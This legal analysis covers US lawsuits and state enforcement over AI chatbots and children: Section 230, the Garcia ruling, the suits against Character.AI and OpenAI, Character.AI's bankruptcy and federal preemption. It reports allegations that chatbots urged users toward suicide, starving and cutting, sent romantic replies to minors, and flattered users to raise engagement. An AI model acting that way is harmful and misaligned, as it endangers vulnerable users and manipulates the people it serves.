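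No appeals court is known to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies. The nearest ruling, *Bouck*, concerns advertising. A federal court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The law firm Katten cautioned in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that the court had only assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and that the decision does not bind other courts. A chatbot company's claim to Section 230 protection looks weaker than the advertising platform's, because the company's model composes the whole reply.

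In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick (2026) criticises the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230* because he sees early dismissal of weak cases as the law's main benefit. A company may now have to pay for a longer court case even if it eventually wins.

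The Next Web (2026) reported in June that courts had rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. That claim goes further than Bouck, and the best-known chatbot ruling, in Garcia v. Character Technologies, addressed free speech, not Section 230. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a narrower trend, in which plaintiffs frame their claims to avoid Section 230, for example by challenging a product's design or marketing instead of treating the company as a publisher.

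### Free speech and the Garcia ruling

The First Amendment limits a state's power to punish speech, including through damages. Character Technologies and Google relied on it when they asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's suicide. They argued that users have a right to receive a chatbot's words. They also warned that a ruling against them could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to a news report on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site.

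On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. A judge at that stage takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She also accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, so she left the defence open.

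Conway then found that Character.AI was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and reporting tools. This distinction is awkward for the attorneys general, whose main complaint in August was about the conversations themselves. Failing to check ages is a design problem, but a court might treat a romantic reply to a child as expression.

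Garcia's claim under Florida's consumer protection law also survived, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported. Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

Eric Goldman, a law professor, thought the ruling was badly wrong. He argued that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only real question is who is speaking. He added that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it says, so Conway's distinction between the two fails. The free-speech group FIRE complained in its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway had performed "only a cursory analysis", although courts had rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

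Goldman is probably right that a chatbot's output is speech, but that would not decide the case, because the First Amendment does not protect all speech. States can punish fraud and the sexual solicitation of a child, and a company has no right to mislead customers about the safety of its product.

The case ended before any court answered these objections. On 7 January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. ABC17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. Conway's ruling can persuade other judges but does not bind them.

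In July 2026, another court refused to dismiss a lawsuit over AI output, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google for defamation over false statements by its AI. The case does not involve children.

### What "knowingly" would require

The attorneys general directed their warning at companies that "knowingly" harm children. A company might know that its chatbot gives children romantic replies without knowing that those replies have harmed anyone, and a prosecutor may have to prove that it knew both.

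Meta's Content Risk Standards would help with the first part, because the company's staff had approved such replies in writing. But the document does not show that Meta knew of an injured child, and Meta could argue that its staff thought the replies were harmless.

A company can also learn of a risk from complaints. Kentucky's attorney general cites a March 2025 email to Character.AI's help centre, in which a user reported that a chatbot had written, "You better throw yourself off the bridge." After that email, the company would find it harder to call a similar reply unforeseeable.

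In Garcia, Conway thought it plausible that Google had "actual knowledge" that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. She relied on allegations that Google had decided in 2021 not to release the underlying chatbot, and that its employees had worried about users reading too much meaning into a model's words. Goldman replied that Google or Character Technologies might have fixed the problem afterwards, a possibility Conway could not consider at that early stage.

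Precautions can help a company defend itself in court. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case about false statements by ChatGPT. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court held that ChatGPT's warnings would stop a reasonable person from taking its output as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. The argument about warnings is weaker for children, who are less likely to read or understand a disclaimer.

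State consumer protection laws often do not require proof of what the company knew, because many states follow federal tests that do not depend on it. Under those tests, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

Knowledge may still affect the penalty. Florida's statute, for instance, allows civil penalties only for wilful violations, where the business knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. In the August letter, the attorneys general thus set themselves a standard that is harder to meet than many of their own laws require.

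### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Ten states have brought the main suits over chatbots and minors, and eight of them signed the August letter. None of these suits is against Meta.

| Filed | Plaintiff | Defendant | Signed the August letter | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2026 | Kentucky | Character Technologies and its founders | Yes | No judgment known; the company is in bankruptcy |
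| 1 June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Yes | In state court; no ruling known on a temporary injunction |
| 14 October 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, West Virginia | OpenAI | Yes | No ruling known |
| 14 October 2026 | Kansas, Montana | OpenAI | No, but both signed the May letter | No ruling known |

Russell Coleman, Kentucky's attorney general, alleges that Character Technologies designed its chatbots to entice children and put engagement ahead of their wellbeing. He first filed the complaint with many details blacked out, then released the full text on 7 October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reported that one chatbot advised a user unhappy about their appearance to "starve yourself for a week or two", and that another suggested new places on the body to cut.

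Coleman alleges that at least some of the users were children, but he does not give every user's age. It is also unclear how the chats came about, and some could have been tests. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz, though it has said that it prioritises users' safety. Google again denied any role in developing the product.

In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), James Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers when it was not. He says minors have become addicted to a product that "feigns human compassion", and that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use it. The suit's ten counts include violations of Florida's consumer protection law, negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, which holds a company responsible for a defective product even if it was not careless, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings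 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Uthmeier also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. In April he had opened a separate criminal investigation of OpenAI over a mass shooting.

OpenAI first fought over which court should hear the case. Uthmeier had accused it of collecting data from children under 13 without verifying their ages, and cited a federal children's privacy law as part of his state claim. OpenAI moved the suit to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Uthmeier had written that he was suing "exclusively under the laws of the State of Florida". In September a federal judge ruled that the court lacked jurisdiction and returned the case to state court, Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida's Suit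 Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported. On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists as under deliberation.

Other states were already preparing to act. In June a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI for information on many topics. The company told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). In September Calvert predicted in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026) that other plaintiffs would use Florida's suit as a model.

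Six weeks later, eight attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion, so that people would trust it and use it more. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm or violence as a result. The states say OpenAI broke their consumer protection laws by misleading the public about these risks. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages.

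These claims are closer to the December letter's concern about flattering and delusional replies than to the August letter's concern about romance with children. Some claims go well beyond both letters. The states also accuse OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents", according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Some ask courts to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values.

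The coalition is also less politically balanced than the one behind the August letter. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all eight attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and would add more. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also said no system can be perfect. OpenAI has a fair point that one harmful reply does not prove a product unsafe, but the states are also suing over what it told parents about the product.

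This focus on marketing helps the states, because OpenAI is plainly responsible for what its advertisements say, whether or not it is responsible for what ChatGPT says. It also limits what they can win, because OpenAI could correct a deception by describing ChatGPT more candidly, without changing what the chatbot writes to children. To force changes in the conversations, the states will probably have to rely on their claims about unfairness or defective design, against which OpenAI's free-speech defence is stronger.

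### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, five days after Coleman released his full complaint. It cited high costs and potential litigation liabilities. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company but generally not a state's suit to enforce its consumer protection laws. Kentucky would still have to seek any money through the bankruptcy court, alongside other creditors.

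Two days later, 40 attorneys general told that court that any sale of the company had to address child safety and privacy. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), several states had been investigating Character.AI since Garcia sued. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states had found possible violations, including exposing minors to sexual content. They had tried and failed to negotiate terms with the company, and only Kentucky's attorney general had sued. Texas had opened its inquiry before the August letter but had not sued.

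Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for minors, but the states pointed out that users could get around the restriction and that a buyer could reverse it. They wanted any buyer to restrict such chats and to check ages by more than a self-declared birthdate, a safeguard the December letter did not include. They also wanted users to have a chance to delete their data before a sale.

That data includes the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Bankruptcy law provides for a privacy ombudsman when a sale would break a company's promise not to transfer personal data, but Bot Mutiny noted that Character.AI's policy makes no such promise. Oregon Attorney General Dan Rayfield, who had not signed the August letter, announced in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) that he had secured a court-appointed monitor to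 review the sale.

Character Technologies then scheduled a 1 December auction of the platform and users' chats. Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and other attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). At least 42 states and the District of Columbia had also objected to a separate sale of a licence to Disney.

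### Meta's settlement

In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion, the states' largest result against the company. The settlement resolves claims about the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram and does not punish Meta for its chatbot rules. States began the lawsuits in 2023, two years before Reuters revealed the Content Risk Standards. The settlement's definition of new social media entrants also excludes chatbot services.

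The settlement does not release Meta from criminal liability, or from claims arising from investigations listed in a Colorado letter of 25 August 2026. It is unclear whether any of those investigations covers Meta's chatbots. If one does, the states that settled can still sue over the Content Risk Standards. Otherwise, Meta could argue that the settlement bars such a suit, and the states could reply that they settled a different dispute.

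New Mexico's judgments against Meta do not clearly settle whether state law reaches what chatbots say to children, either. The Next Web described the March 2026 jury verdict as one about social media addiction, and the verdict is not known to rest on evidence about Meta's chatbots.

### States or Congress

Supporters of federal rules argue that a company offers the same chatbot everywhere and cannot sensibly build it to fifty specifications. They also argue that conflicting state laws would burden small developers most. OpenAI made a related argument in response to the October suits, calling for policies that cover the whole industry and "not just one company".

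State officials reply that Congress has left a gap and that they already have investigators and laws they can use. Thirty-six attorneys general took this position when they opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. But state legislatures are also open to industry influence. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were helping to draft state chatbot rules while seeking exemptions for some of their main products.

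Federal efforts to limit state AI laws have so far had little direct legal effect. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, two days after the December letter. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. He asked that the draft spare state laws on child safety, but did not expressly limit the task force in the same way. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law that did so.

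Even a federal override might not stop the suits against OpenAI, because most of their claims rest on general consumer protection statutes, which apply to toys and used cars as well as chatbots. Goldman similarly wrote that the 2025 moratorium's effect on lawsuits like Garcia's would depend on its final wording.
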